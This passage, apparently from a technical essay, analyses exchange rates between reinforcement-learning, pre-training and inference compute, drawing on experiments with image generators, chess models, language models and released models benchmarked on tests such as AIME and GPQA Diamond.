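The fitted ceilings were less reliable than the curves. For the mixed run on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the S-curve's ceiling was 48.5% when fitted against GPU-hours and 38.0% when fitted against training steps. Cheng, Huang and colleagues warn against treating such values as real limits on what a model can reach.

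Their straight-line fits are more useful for estimating r. The table converts the slopes to percentage points per tenfold increase in GPU-hours.

| Benchmark | Mathematics run | Mixed run |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 21.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.8 | 10.9 |
| MATH-500 | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 2.9 | 4.5 |

The two AIME 2024 slopes are on either side of the 16.5 points that Ord read from o1's chart. Combined with o1's inference slope of 30 points, they would give an r of 0.43 for the mathematics run and 0.73 for the mixed run. The comparison is rough because the inference slope comes from a different model. But the two runs used the same base model and algorithm, so a modest change in the training problems may move r by this much. The differences between benchmarks are even larger.

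The same runs also show how much an RL curve flattens as answers get longer. The AIME 2024 slopes are 18 and 31 points per tenfold increase when measured against training steps instead of GPU-hours. Across the five benchmarks, the slopes against compute were 22–31% lower than those against steps. Ord's argument about DeepSeek's answer lengths implied a 50% reduction. If the effect on o1 was as large as in these runs, removing it would raise r from 0.5 to about 0.7, rather than to 1, as Ord's figure would.

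Performance can keep rising linearly with the logarithm of compute for longer when the score has no upper limit. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents without any language model in two game environments, Starpilot and Craftax. They calculated Elo ratings by comparing every pair of agents on the same set of levels. The rating rose by 241 points per tenfold increase in compute in Starpilot and by 224 in Craftax, and the trend continued when they used up to 100 times more compute. The agents' average game scores did not extrapolate as well. Zheng and colleagues still doubt that every RL task has a scaling law, because the best model size in Craftax did not always increase with compute.

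### How pre-training changes the returns to RL

The base model affects both where an RL curve starts and how steeply it rises. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* reports experiments with language models that read and write only chess moves. These models need little enough compute that they can be trained many times. They first learned to predict moves in human games, then to imitate written-out lines of play, and finally to solve puzzles through RL, which rewarded them only if every move in the solution was correct.

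Across 36 combinations of pre-training and RL, the researchers fitted straight lines of the form

R = R_ref + g · log10(C / C_ref)

where R_ref is the score at a fixed amount of RL compute, C_ref, and g is the gain from ten times more. A model's pre-training loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, was an excellent guide to R_ref. The rank correlation between them was 0.93 at 10^16 operations of RL and 0.99 at 10^20. The slope g rose with the logarithm of the number of pre-training tokens, with a correlation of 0.84, and depended less on model size.

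The same pattern appeared in a one-billion-parameter language model when the researchers started RL from 14 checkpoints, taken after 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of pre-training on mostly mathematical text. With more pre-training, each tenfold increase in RL compute therefore improves performance more. More pre-training also raises r, unless it steepens the inference curve by just as much.

RL can improve a model's accuracy on easy problems early in pre-training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), RL raised a billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from about 2% to 18% after only 4 billion tokens of pre-training. Some repeats of the run with different random seeds showed no improvement. On harder problems, the mix of pre-training data mattered more than model size.

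*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* seems to contradict the chess result, because RL helped less in its experiments as pre-training covered the task more completely. RL helped most when models had seen some hard problems but had not mastered them, raising their pass@128 on even harder problems by more than 22 points.

The two findings are consistent if a model's returns to RL first rise with pre-training and then fall as it has less left to learn. The chess slopes come from puzzles of intermediate difficulty, which none of the models came close to mastering. On easier puzzles, where the strongest models were near the maximum score, their slopes were smaller too.

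### Varying training and inference together

Unlike Jones's work on Hex, none of these studies measured a full set of equal-performance curves, but two varied both budgets to some extent. The chess study recorded pass@1 and pass@16 during RL. Pass@1 rose steadily, while pass@16 was nearly flat for all but the smallest model. Extra pre-training often raised pass@16 more than the same compute used for RL.

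The training slope a is therefore large for a single answer but close to zero for 16 answers with a perfect selector. In the 16-answer case, r for RL compute is also close to zero, even though the same RL is valuable when only one answer can be sampled.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested up to 1,024 answers per problem, but only on the base model and on each trained model at step 200. For the mathematics run, the fitted RL ceiling on AIME 2024 was 36%, but the trained model solved 54% of the problems when it had four attempts at each and a perfect selector. In this case, extra inference compute still improves results near the RL ceiling, as assumed in the example with an r of 0.18, though a real selector would make some mistakes.

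These results don't give a value for r because they include only one level of RL above zero. ScaleRL's run with longer answers doesn't give one either, because it changed the training method and the permitted inference compute at the same time. Measuring r properly would require testing snapshots from throughout one RL run, each at several fixed answer lengths and numbers of samples. The tests would also have to be repeated for other recipes and base models, since both change the training slope.

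## One answer from a trained model against many from an untrained one

Measuring the sample exchange rate N* takes much less compute than measuring r, because it requires only one finished RL model and its base model.

### N* for image generators

Bhatnagar measured N* for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model, and a public version of it trained with the RL method Flow-GRPO. The reward came from GenEval, a benchmark that uses a program to detect the objects in an image and check their number, colours and positions. Both models generated at least 32 images for each of 398 new prompts, such as five teddy bears or a crown to the right of a sunflower. Both use the same compute per image, so N* is also a ratio of compute here, apart from the small amount needed to run the selector.

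An image counted as correct only if it passed two automatic checks. In one, a vision-language model (a language model that can also read images) answered separate questions about each object. The other detected objects and applied GenEval's rules. Bhatnagar set out the main test in a written plan before generating any test images. The test compared one image from the RL-trained model with the one that a different vision-language model, which could be used in practice, picked from 16 base-model images.

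A single image from the base model was correct for 41.2% of the prompts, compared with 68.0% for a single image from the RL-trained model. With a perfect selector, the base model needed 7.5 images to match one image from the RL-trained model (95% interval 5.9 to 10.0). With the practical selector, choosing from 16 base-model images gave 58.8%, 9.3 points below the RL-trained model's single image, and choosing from 32 gave 60.3%.

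The table adds three more comparisons. DiffusionNFT is another RL method applied to the same base model, and FLUX.1-dev is a different image generator with its own RL version. In the last comparison, the model had to draw an image containing specified text, and the practical selector was a program that reads the text in the image. The fourth column shows what N* would be if every prompt were equally hard, using the formula derived earlier.

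| Comparison | One base image | One RL image | N* if equally hard | N*, perfect selector | N*, practical selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, Flow-GRPO | 41.2% | 68.0% | 2.1 | 7.5 | above 32 |
| Stable Diffusion, DiffusionNFT | 41.2% | 63.5% | 1.9 | 5.2 | above 32 |
| FLUX.1-dev, Flow-GRPO | 46.0% | 70.3% | 2.0 | 6.4 | above 32 |
| Stable Diffusion, drawing text | 32.8% | 57.5% | 2.2 | 3.3 | 5.6 |

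The measured values are all higher than the formula predicts, because the prompts vary in difficulty. Bhatnagar also tested a more realistic prediction, which lets difficulty vary but assumes that RL multiplies the odds of a correct image by the same factor on every prompt, as ideal reweighting would. The best estimate of that factor was 6.1, which implies an N* of 4.5, but the measured N* for the same base model, at the settings RL started from, was 7.2.

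The uniform factor also predicts that the RL model would get 61.5% of the prompts right, 6.5 points below its actual score. In simulations, errors in estimating the factor explained only 1.7 of those points. RL had improved accuracy on the hard prompts, where sampling takes the most compute, by more than uniform reweighting would.

N* also depends on the RL run. A second Flow-GRPO run by other researchers gave an N* of 8.7. A run without the penalty for moving away from the base model produced a less accurate model, with 58.1% of its images correct. Using the practical selector to choose among 16 base images matched that accuracy. The runs may have differed in other ways, such as length, so this is weak evidence about the penalty.

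Giving the RL model a second image roughly doubles the number of base images needed to match it. With a perfect selector for both models, matching two RL images took 15.6 base images, and matching four took more than 32.

### Where more samples are no substitute

The average of 7.5 combines two different kinds of prompt. About a fifth of the prompts specify a position, such as one object to the left of another. On these, even 32 base images with a perfect selector did not match one RL image. On the other prompts, N* was 3.9.

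Bhatnagar also had people look through up to eight images from the base model per prompt for a correct one. On prompts that didn't specify a position, three base images were enough to match one image from the RL model. At least one of the three was correct for 76.2% of prompts, and the single RL image was correct for 75.9%. On prompts that specified a position, at least one of eight base images was correct for only 51.9% of prompts, while a single RL image was correct for 92.4%. The same person judged a prompt's base images one after another, which may have slightly favoured the base model, but this can't explain such a large difference between the two kinds of prompt.

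RL helped very little on prompts with two counts, such as three books and four bottles, possibly because the training prompts had asked for a count of only one kind of object. One image from the RL model was correct for 16.1% of these prompts, and a perfect selector needed only 1.7 images from the base model to match that. A test with more of these prompts and fewer about positions would have given a much lower N* for the same two models.

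Another experiment helps explain the result for positions. An image generator starts from random noise and removes it in steps, here 40. On 33 prompts where RL had helped a lot, Bhatnagar had one model begin each image and the other finish it. When the RL model took the first 8 steps and the base model took the other 32, the images kept 89% of the gain from RL. In the reverse order, they kept 30%. The early steps set the layout, so RL seems to have mainly improved the model's layouts. The base model's layouts are usually wrong for position prompts, so drawing more images from it mostly produces more wrong layouts.

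For some prompts, the base model could not produce a correct image in any practical number of samples. Bhatnagar gave both models up to 128 attempts at the harder prompts, and people checked the cases that only one model seemed to solve. The RL model alone solved 20 prompts and the base model alone solved 3. The base model solved half of those 20 when given 1,024 attempts at each. Eight of the other ten combined a position with unusual colours, such as a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza. People checked only the images that the automatic judges had accepted, so the base model may have solved a few more.

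### The role of the selector

The 16 base images included a correct one for 75.6% of the prompts, above the RL model's 68.0%, but the practical selector picked a correct one for only 58.8%. The selector therefore caused most of the overall shortfall, although on position prompts the 16 images often included no correct one.

A little arithmetic shows why drawing more samples may not fix this. Suppose a selector accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones, and the model keeps answering until the selector accepts. If the model is right with probability p, the accepted answer is correct with probability

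p / (p + 0.05 · (1 − p))

For p = 0.10, the limit on accuracy is 69%, however many samples the model draws. In an earlier example, a base model that was right 10% of the time needed N* = 15 samples, with a perfect selector, to match a trained model that was right 78% of the time. With this slightly imperfect selector, the base model never reaches 78%, so N* does not exist. For p = 0.01, the limit is only 17%, so an imperfect selector reduces accuracy most on the questions where the model needs many samples.

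Better selectors helped somewhat with the images. In one human check, replacing the selector with a version almost five times larger reduced the base model's shortfall from 6.5 points to 2.3. But the improvement was less than a point when scores from the automatic judges were averaged over many sets of 16 images, so some of that gain may have been luck. GenEval's own scoring program, which had supplied the reward for RL, was a worse selector than the vision-language model, so a good training reward is not necessarily a good selector. Using the practical selector to choose among 16 images also raised the RL model's score from 68.0% to 77.8%.

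The choice of judge can change which method appears to win. People found the selected base image correct for 70.4% of the prompts and the RL image correct for 75.9%, a lead of 5.5 points for RL. On the same images, RL led by 10.8 points when scored by the object-detection judge, but the base model led by 0.5 points when scored by the vision-language judge.

Each judge favoured the method that had used a similar scorer. The detecting judge and the RL reward classified colours with the same program, and the judge accepted 90% of the correct RL images but only 79% of the correct base images. The vision-language judge accepted 35% of the wrong base images and 19% of the wrong RL images. A similar model had already picked each base image as the best of 16, so the remaining errors tended to be ones that such models miss. An N* based on a single automatic judge could therefore be far too high or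 far too low.

Language models show a similar gap between perfect and practical selection. Mittal and colleagues did not calculate N*, but their scores bound it. The table compares one answer from an RL-trained model with the answer selected from 16 that the model generated before RL, either by majority vote or by perfect selection. HMMT is a mathematics tournament run by students at Harvard and MIT.

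| Test | Model | One base answer | Vote among 16 | Perfect selection from 16 | One RL answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-3B | 58.3% | 66.3% | 87.5% | 66.9% |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-3B | 38.2% | 49.3% | 76.3% | 51.5% |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B | 29.5% | 37.8% | 45.6% | 40.9% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B | 27.6% | 30.0% | 40.0% | 32.2% |
| HMMT 2025 | Qwen3-4B | 9.4% | 12.2% | 21.1% | 16.6% |

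In every row, N* is below 16 with a perfect selector, while 16 answers are not enough with a vote. Many more answers might not be enough either, because a vote picks the model's most common answer, which is often wrong on hard problems.

Before automatic checks became a common source of reward, best-of-N and RL usually both relied on a reward model trained on human preferences, and researchers were already comparing the two. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) was a language model that answered questions by browsing the web. People preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time, but preferred an RL-trained model's answer to that baseline only 58% of the time. Combining the two methods added little. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of people and applied both methods to smaller reward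 models trained on its labels. Under either method, the large model's score rose and then fell as optimisation exploited the smaller model's mistakes, and RL moved much further from the base model for the same improvement. More recent work has shown that the two methods converge in theory, and Bhatnagar found little sign of such exploitation with up to 32 images. RL has also done better against best-of-N than it did in WebGPT where a program can supply the reward. One RL sample beat 16 base samples when a practical selector chose among them in Bhatnagar's main test, and when a vote did so in all five rows above.

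### Sampling without a selector

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed a way to use more inference compute that needs neither a selector nor a reward. Their method, power sampling, draws answers in proportion to

p(answer)^α

where p is the base model's probability for the whole answer and α is 4 in most of their experiments. If one answer is twice as probable as another, power sampling makes it 16 times as probable. The method is a direct test of the idea that RL mostly sharpens the base model, because it sharpens without any training.

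Lowering a language model's temperature sharpens the probabilities of each next token, which has a different effect from sharpening the probabilities of whole answers. Suppose a model begins a solution in one of two ways. The first has a probability of 40% and always continues in the same way. The second has a probability of 60% but then splits evenly between two continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 30%. With α = 4, power sampling gives the first opening a weight of 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 and the second 2 × 0.3⁴ = 0.0162, so it picks the first 61% of the time. Lowering the temperature instead gives the openings weights of 0.4⁴ and 0.6⁴, so the model picks the first only 16% of the time, even though it leads to the most probable answer.

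Calculating these weights exactly would require listing every possible answer. Karan and Du instead approximate the result with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method in statistics. It builds the answer in blocks of 192 tokens:

1. The model writes the next block at a low temperature.
2. The algorithm picks a random point anywhere in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it, up to the end of the current block.
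3. The algorithm compares the two versions. It replaces the old version with the new one with probability

   min(1, [p(new)^α · q(old)] / [p(old)^α · q(new)])

   where q is the probability that the rewriting step would produce that version. Dividing by q stops a version from winning merely because the model proposes it often.
4. After ten attempted rewrites, the algorithm moves on to the next block.

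The table compares the results with those of GRPO, the RL method used to train DeepSeek-R1. The RL models were trained only on mathematics problems, while HumanEval is a set of short programming tasks.

| Model | Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
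| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

On MATH-500, power sampling brought the two Qwen models within four points of RL, and on HumanEval it did better than RL. Its largest lead over RL was nearly 60 points, with Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, but that RL run had made the model worse at programming, so the gap is little evidence of how power sampling compares with good RL.

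Much of the improvement also came from lowering the temperature, which takes no extra compute. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the lower temperature accounted for 19.4 of the 25.2 points that power sampling gained over ordinary sampling. The rewriting added the other 5.8 points and generated about 8.8 times as many tokens, which works out to about 6 points per order of magnitude of inference compute. This is close to the 5 points that o1 gained from voting on AIME, and far below the 30 or so that Ord read from o1's chart for longer thinking.

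The number of tokens is roughly

(rewrites per block) · T² / (4B)

for an answer of T tokens in blocks of B. The average MATH-500 answer had 679 tokens, and 10 × 679 / (4 × 192) gives the factor of 8.8. An answer that filled the maximum length of 3,072 tokens would take about 40 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Karan and Du note that a factor of 8.8 is close to the compute for one pass of RL over the same number of questions, with eight answers to each, but power sampling pays it again on every new question.

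Accuracy rose by 3–4 points as the number of rewrites per block increased from two to ten, then stayed roughly level. Beyond ten rewrites per block, the method can't substitute more inference compute for training.

Mittal and colleagues compared power sampling with RL on easier and harder problems. With Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500, power sampling scored 65.8% and RL 66.9%. Beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial answers as it writes, scored 69.2% and took only slightly longer than ordinary sampling. Power sampling took far longer than either. It also has to make its rewrites one after another, whereas best-of-N can draw all its answers at once.

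Power sampling fell much further short of RL on competition problems. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B scored 27.6% with power sampling, compared with 29.5% with ordinary sampling and 40.9% after RL.

The comparison with ordinary sampling may be somewhat unfair to power sampling. The two should perform the same when α is 1, but in Mittal and colleagues' tests, power sampling with α at 1 scored only 22.4% on AIME 2024, 7 points below ordinary sampling. Some of the deficit may therefore come from the program they used or its settings. Raising α to 4 improved on the 22.4%, but the result was still 13 points below RL.

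### Whether base models catch up

If RL only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, its advantage over the base model should disappear when both get many attempts. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k attempts is correct. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up as k became large, and often overtook them.

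Suppose, for example, that a base model has a 0.10 probability of solving each problem in a test on any one attempt. After RL, the model solves 80% of the problems with probability 0.90 but never solves the rest, because training has removed the less common approaches those problems need. RL raises pass@1 from 10% to 72%. With 16 attempts per problem, however, the base model solves 81% of the problems and the RL model 80%, and with more attempts the base model approaches 100%.

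In this test both models get k attempts, while N* allows the RL model only one. In the example, 13 base answers match one RL answer, but the base model overtakes the RL model at 16 attempts each. Pass@k also assumes a perfect selector. The crossing therefore matters mainly when answers can be checked reliably, as with formal proofs or well-tested code, and when the budget allows many attempts.

Very large values of k can make base models look more capable than they are. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. A correct final number is weak evidence that the model can solve the problem, unless someone also checks its reasoning.

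In other experiments, RL-trained models stayed ahead even as the number of attempts grew. Nvidia's *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that its RL-trained model kept its lead up to 1,024 attempts. In Bhatnagar's test with images, the RL-trained model's lead shrank from 26.8 points with one attempt to 11.8 with 32, but the base model never overtook it. On the hardest prompts, the RL-trained model was still 14.1 points ahead with 128 attempts.

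The difficulty of the test seems to matter. In Mittal and colleagues' experiments, RL barely changed pass@16 for Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500, where it was already 87.5%. For Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024, RL raised pass@16 from 45.6% to 66.7%. Training limited answers to 4,096 tokens, so if the test used a similar limit, part of the increase may have come from the model learning to finish in time.

The training before RL may matter too. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* compared two ways of training a billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. When the model first learned to imitate worked solutions, RL raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32, whereas RL applied directly to the pre-trained model raised both. This suggests that imitation can cause some of the loss of variety that others have attributed to RL. Imitation before RL doesn't always lead to this loss, though, because AceReason-Nemotron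 had also learned from another model's worked solutions before its RL.

An agent can use more inference compute by making more attempts or by making each attempt longer. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) varied both and measured what they call pass@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows T rounds of interaction. In this case, each round was a search of a small text collection. Some questions require two searches in sequence. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the agent has to find out who directed the film before it can look up that person. If each attempt allows only one search, more attempts can't make up for the missing second search.

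Zhai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RL on 200 questions and tested it on 100 questions that needed two linked searches. With one attempt of up to five rounds, the original model scored slightly higher than the RL model, at 36.3% against 33.5%. The RL model caught up at about four attempts, and with 64 attempts it solved 81 questions while the original solved 77. By the definition of N*, this RL was worth no more than one sample from the original model, even though it helped when both models had many attempts.

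RL gained five questions and lost one. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 22% of the time. A separate set of 100 questions, which needed two unrelated searches, gave the same five-to-one split. For both sets combined, the chance is about 4%, which is moderate evidence that RL helped with many attempts. It is weaker evidence that the original model could never have answered the five questions gained, because a model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a more than 50% chance of failing 64 times in a row.

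The study also supports the concern about imitation. A third model, trained on expert demonstrations for the same 200 questions, solved only 73 of the 100 linked questions. Extra attempts help less when most of them repeat an earlier sequence of searches. In 64 attempts at a question, this model tried about 15 different sequences on average, compared with 40 for the original model and 46 for the RL model.

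Mittal and colleagues and Zhai and colleagues ran RL for at most 1,000 steps, so their results don't show whether much longer runs would keep raising pass@k. Together, the experiments show that the benefit of RL can shrink, persist or grow as the number of attempts increases, depending on the task and the training, so RL is not worth a fixed number of samples.

### Training for the sampling method

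RL normally rewards each answer separately, even if users will later draw many answers and keep one. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, changed the training objective to match the way the model will be used. With N attempts and a perfect selector, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)^N, as before. Its derivative with respect to p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is

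N · (1 − p)^(N−1)

which is how much a small increase in p helps. Their method for RL multiplies each training update by this factor. For N = 64, the factor is 34 on a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, 0.08 at 10%, and practically zero at 50%. Training therefore concentrates on problems that 64 attempts might still miss and nearly ignores the rest.

For majority voting, the weight is largest on problems where the correct answer is close to winning the vote. For best-of-N with a scorer, the weight is essentially the factor by which best-of-N multiplies an answer's probability, so training favours the answers that best-of-N would select.

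Ousherovitch and Tewari first tested the idea with supervised training, in which the model learns from correct answers instead of its own attempts. Here the method uses a related weight that also accounts for the logarithm in the usual training objective. They trained Mistral-7B, an open language model, on competition mathematics problems.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@32 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
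| Standard | 15.8% | 46.3% | 53.7% | 59.8% |
| For 4 attempts | 15.2% | 49.2% | 57.5% | 63.8% |
| For 16 attempts | 14.5% | 50.9% | 59.8% | 66.2% |
| For 64 attempts | 13.5% | 49.4% | 59.3% | 67.6% |

Optimizing for 64 attempts during training lowered pass@1 by 2.3 points and raised pass@64 by 7.8 points. It also cut the number of samples needed to solve about 59% of the problems from 64 to roughly 32, without using more training compute. The gains for majority voting were smaller. With 64 votes, the best model reached 26.2%, compared with 23.9% after standard training, and each score had a standard error of about 2 points.

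These results complicate the exchange rate because the same amount of training can produce either better single answers or larger gains from extra inference compute. A developer who expects users to sample one answer would choose the standard model, while one with a reliable checker and enough compute for 64 attempts would choose the model trained for multiple attempts. Ranking the two models by N* would give the wrong order for the second developer, since N* is based on only a single answer from the trained model.

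The opposite approach is to train the model so that it needs only one sample. Ousherovitch and Tewari describe an earlier method, BoNBoN, that trains a model to give a single answer resembling the one best-of-N would have chosen. AlphaGo Zero's network similarly learned to propose the moves that its search had found.

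## Comparisons across released models

Measuring N* requires both an RL-trained model and its base model, and outsiders often have only one of them. They can instead compare released models that differ in training compute and in the number of tokens they use. If the model with less training compute matches the other by generating more tokens, both lie on the same equal-performance curve. This requires no new training runs, but released models also differ in many other ways. Most of these comparisons also count all of a model's training compute, which was usually mostly pre-training.

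### Techniques for trading one kind of compute for the other

*Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) surveyed five techniques for exchanging training and inference compute more than a year before o1. The table gives its results, taken from Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. The two middle columns show the maximum orders of magnitude each technique can trade, and the ratio of the two is an average r.

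| Technique | Training | Inference | Average r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Tree search | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Pruning | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Repeated sampling, expensive checks | 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checks | 3 | 6 | 2.0 |

In the first row, a small model matches a larger one by training on much more text than usual. Training takes more compute, but generating each token later takes less. Pruning removes weights that contribute little. The fifth technique, chain of thought, has no row because models at the time either used it or didn't, so there was no range to measure.

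Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb is that each technique can save about one order of magnitude of either training or inference compute, in exchange for somewhat more than one order of the other. The rule works in both directions because the savings come from different techniques. Repeated sampling adds 1.45 orders of inference compute for each order of training compute it saves (r = 1.45). Training a small model for longer adds 1.7 orders of training compute for each order of inference compute it saves (r = 0.6). No single exchange rate could produce both results, because at r = 1.45, saving an order of inference compute should add only 0.7 orders of training compute.

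The equal-performance curves are therefore roughly L-shaped. With training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute on the vertical axis, r is very high on the vertical arm, where a huge increase in inference saves hardly any training. It is close to zero on the horizontal arm, where more training saves hardly any inference. The useful trade-offs are near the corner, and Villalobos and Atkinson counted only the part of each curve where the marginal rate was better than 6 to 1. They expected combinations of techniques to save two or three orders of magnitude at most. For example, pruning and training a small model for longer both work by shrinking the model, so their savings overlap.

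Villalobos and Atkinson made an exception for tasks where a program can easily check answers and failed attempts do no harm, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests or proving a theorem formally. On these tasks, drawing more samples is useful for up to six extra orders of magnitude of inference compute, which replace three orders of magnitude of training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson expected few economically important tasks to meet these conditions. When checking is difficult, the useful range shrinks to about one and a half orders of magnitude of extra inference compute.

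Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* summarises this survey and Jones's work on Hex by equating one order of magnitude of inference compute with 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude of pre-training compute, which means r is between 1 and 2. The 1.5 in Ord's estimate of a millionfold increase in RL is the midpoint of that range.

### A small model against one 14 times larger

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, made an early direct comparison between PaLM 2-S*, a Google language model, and a version with about 14 times more parameters. The larger model gave one answer to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. The smaller model could use extra inference compute either to revise its own answers repeatedly or to search among partial solutions using a reward model that scored each step. The researchers sorted the problems into five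 difficulty levels, based on 2,048 attempts at each problem by the smaller model, and chose the best settings for each level.

They gave both models the same total compute, including pre-training. Multiplying the number of parameters by M, with the same training data, multiplies both the pre-training compute and the compute per generated token by M. The smaller model can match that total if it multiplies its own inference compute by

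M + 3 · (M − 1) · D_pre / D_inf

where D_pre is the number of tokens in pre-training and D_inf is the number the model would otherwise generate over its lifetime. The 3 appears because training takes about three times as many operations per token as generating text.

For M = 14, the smaller model can use about 258 times as many tokens per question if the ratio D_inf/D_pre is 0.16, 63 times as many if it is 0.79, and 16 times as many if it is 22. The factor is larger when there are fewer questions to answer because the compute saved on pre-training is divided among fewer of them.

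On easy and medium problems, the smaller model generally did better at the two lower loads. On the hardest problems, extra inference compute barely helped, and the larger model did better. Snell and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of compute are not exchangeable one for one.

Their comparison also puts an upper limit on r where the smaller model won. Each of the smaller model's tokens takes a fourteenth of the compute, so generating 258 times as many tokens takes about 18 times the larger model's compute per question. The larger model's extra 1.15 orders of magnitude of pre-training compute therefore replaced at most 1.27 orders of magnitude of inference compute, so r was at most 1.1. Where the smaller model won with 63 times as many tokens, r was at most about 0.6. But the test somewhat favoured the smaller model, because the larger one got no search or revision, and the researchers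 used the correct answers to judge difficulty and left out the compute for the 2,048 attempts.

Later studies have mostly strengthened the case for small models. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that small models with well-chosen search methods beat much larger ones on mathematics while using 100 to 1,000 times less total compute. Some of these small models had additional training in reasoning, so not all of that advantage comes from search.

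Snell and colleagues took their models as given, whereas *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* asks how developers should train a model if they know users will sample from it repeatedly. A fixed compute budget per question might allow one sample from a 70-billion-parameter model or ten from a 7-billion-parameter model. The best choice was a much smaller model than usual, trained on far more than the customary 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers confirmed this by training such models, and the advantage remained after fine-tuning. But their models had fewer than a billion parameters and did simple tasks, and scoring by pass@k assumes that a correct answer can always be picked out from the samples. The result therefore applies most directly to the tasks that Villalobos and Atkinson treated as an exception.

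*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 open models by operations per question. By reasoning for longer, models with 1 to 8 billion parameters often matched the accuracy of models with more than 30 billion, while still using less compute. On each test, accuracy rose steeply with compute up to a point and then flattened. The study leaves out training compute, so r can't be calculated from it.

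### Recent models on GPQA Diamond

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) provides the most direct test of Villalobos and Atkinson's rule on recent models. It combines test results and token counts from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Ruiloba Portilla grouped the results by training compute and tokens used, then averaged the ten best scores in each group.

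On GPQA Diamond, models with about 10^25 operations of training reached a score of 70% with 111,300 tokens. Those with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. These are totals for a run of the whole test. Ruiloba Portilla describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but

log10(1,600,000 / 111,300) = 1.16

The smaller training budget therefore required 14 times as many tokens, or 1.16 orders of magnitude more, while a gap of 1.4 orders would mean 25 times as many. Both figures fit "somewhat more than one", and 1.16 happens to be almost the same as Jones's 1.18 for Hex. On a test of reasoning over long documents, the gap for ten times less training was about one order of magnitude.

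Tokens are a poor measure of compute here because models with more training tend to be larger. Model size grows with the square root of training compute under the usual rule for making the best use of a training budget. Ten times the training compute therefore produces a model 3.2 times larger, which needs 3.2 times the operations per token. The model with less training uses 14 times the tokens but only 4.5 times the compute, so r falls from 1.16 in tokens to 0.66 in compute. Very long answers partly offset this because they require more operations for attention, which relates each token to the earlier ones and which the rule of two operations per parameter ignores. Prucs and colleagues calculate that attention can account for more than half of all operations at 32,000 tokens.

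The gap in training compute is also uncertain. Each group covers half an order of magnitude, so two models from groups nominally ten times apart could differ by 3 to 32 times. Dividing 1.16 by those gaps, measured in orders of magnitude, gives r between 0.8 and 2.3. Most companies don't disclose how much compute they used, and errors in the estimates would widen this range further.

Averaging the ten best scores favors ranges of training compute with more results. The top ten of 50 results are a more select group than the top ten of 12, so the range with 50 looks better even if the models in both are equally good.

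Newer models also benefit from better training methods. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates from the same two sources that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls by 1.76 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, a model released seven months later can match an earlier one trained with ten times as much compute. If the models in the lower group were newer on average, the 14-fold difference in tokens understates the value of training compute.

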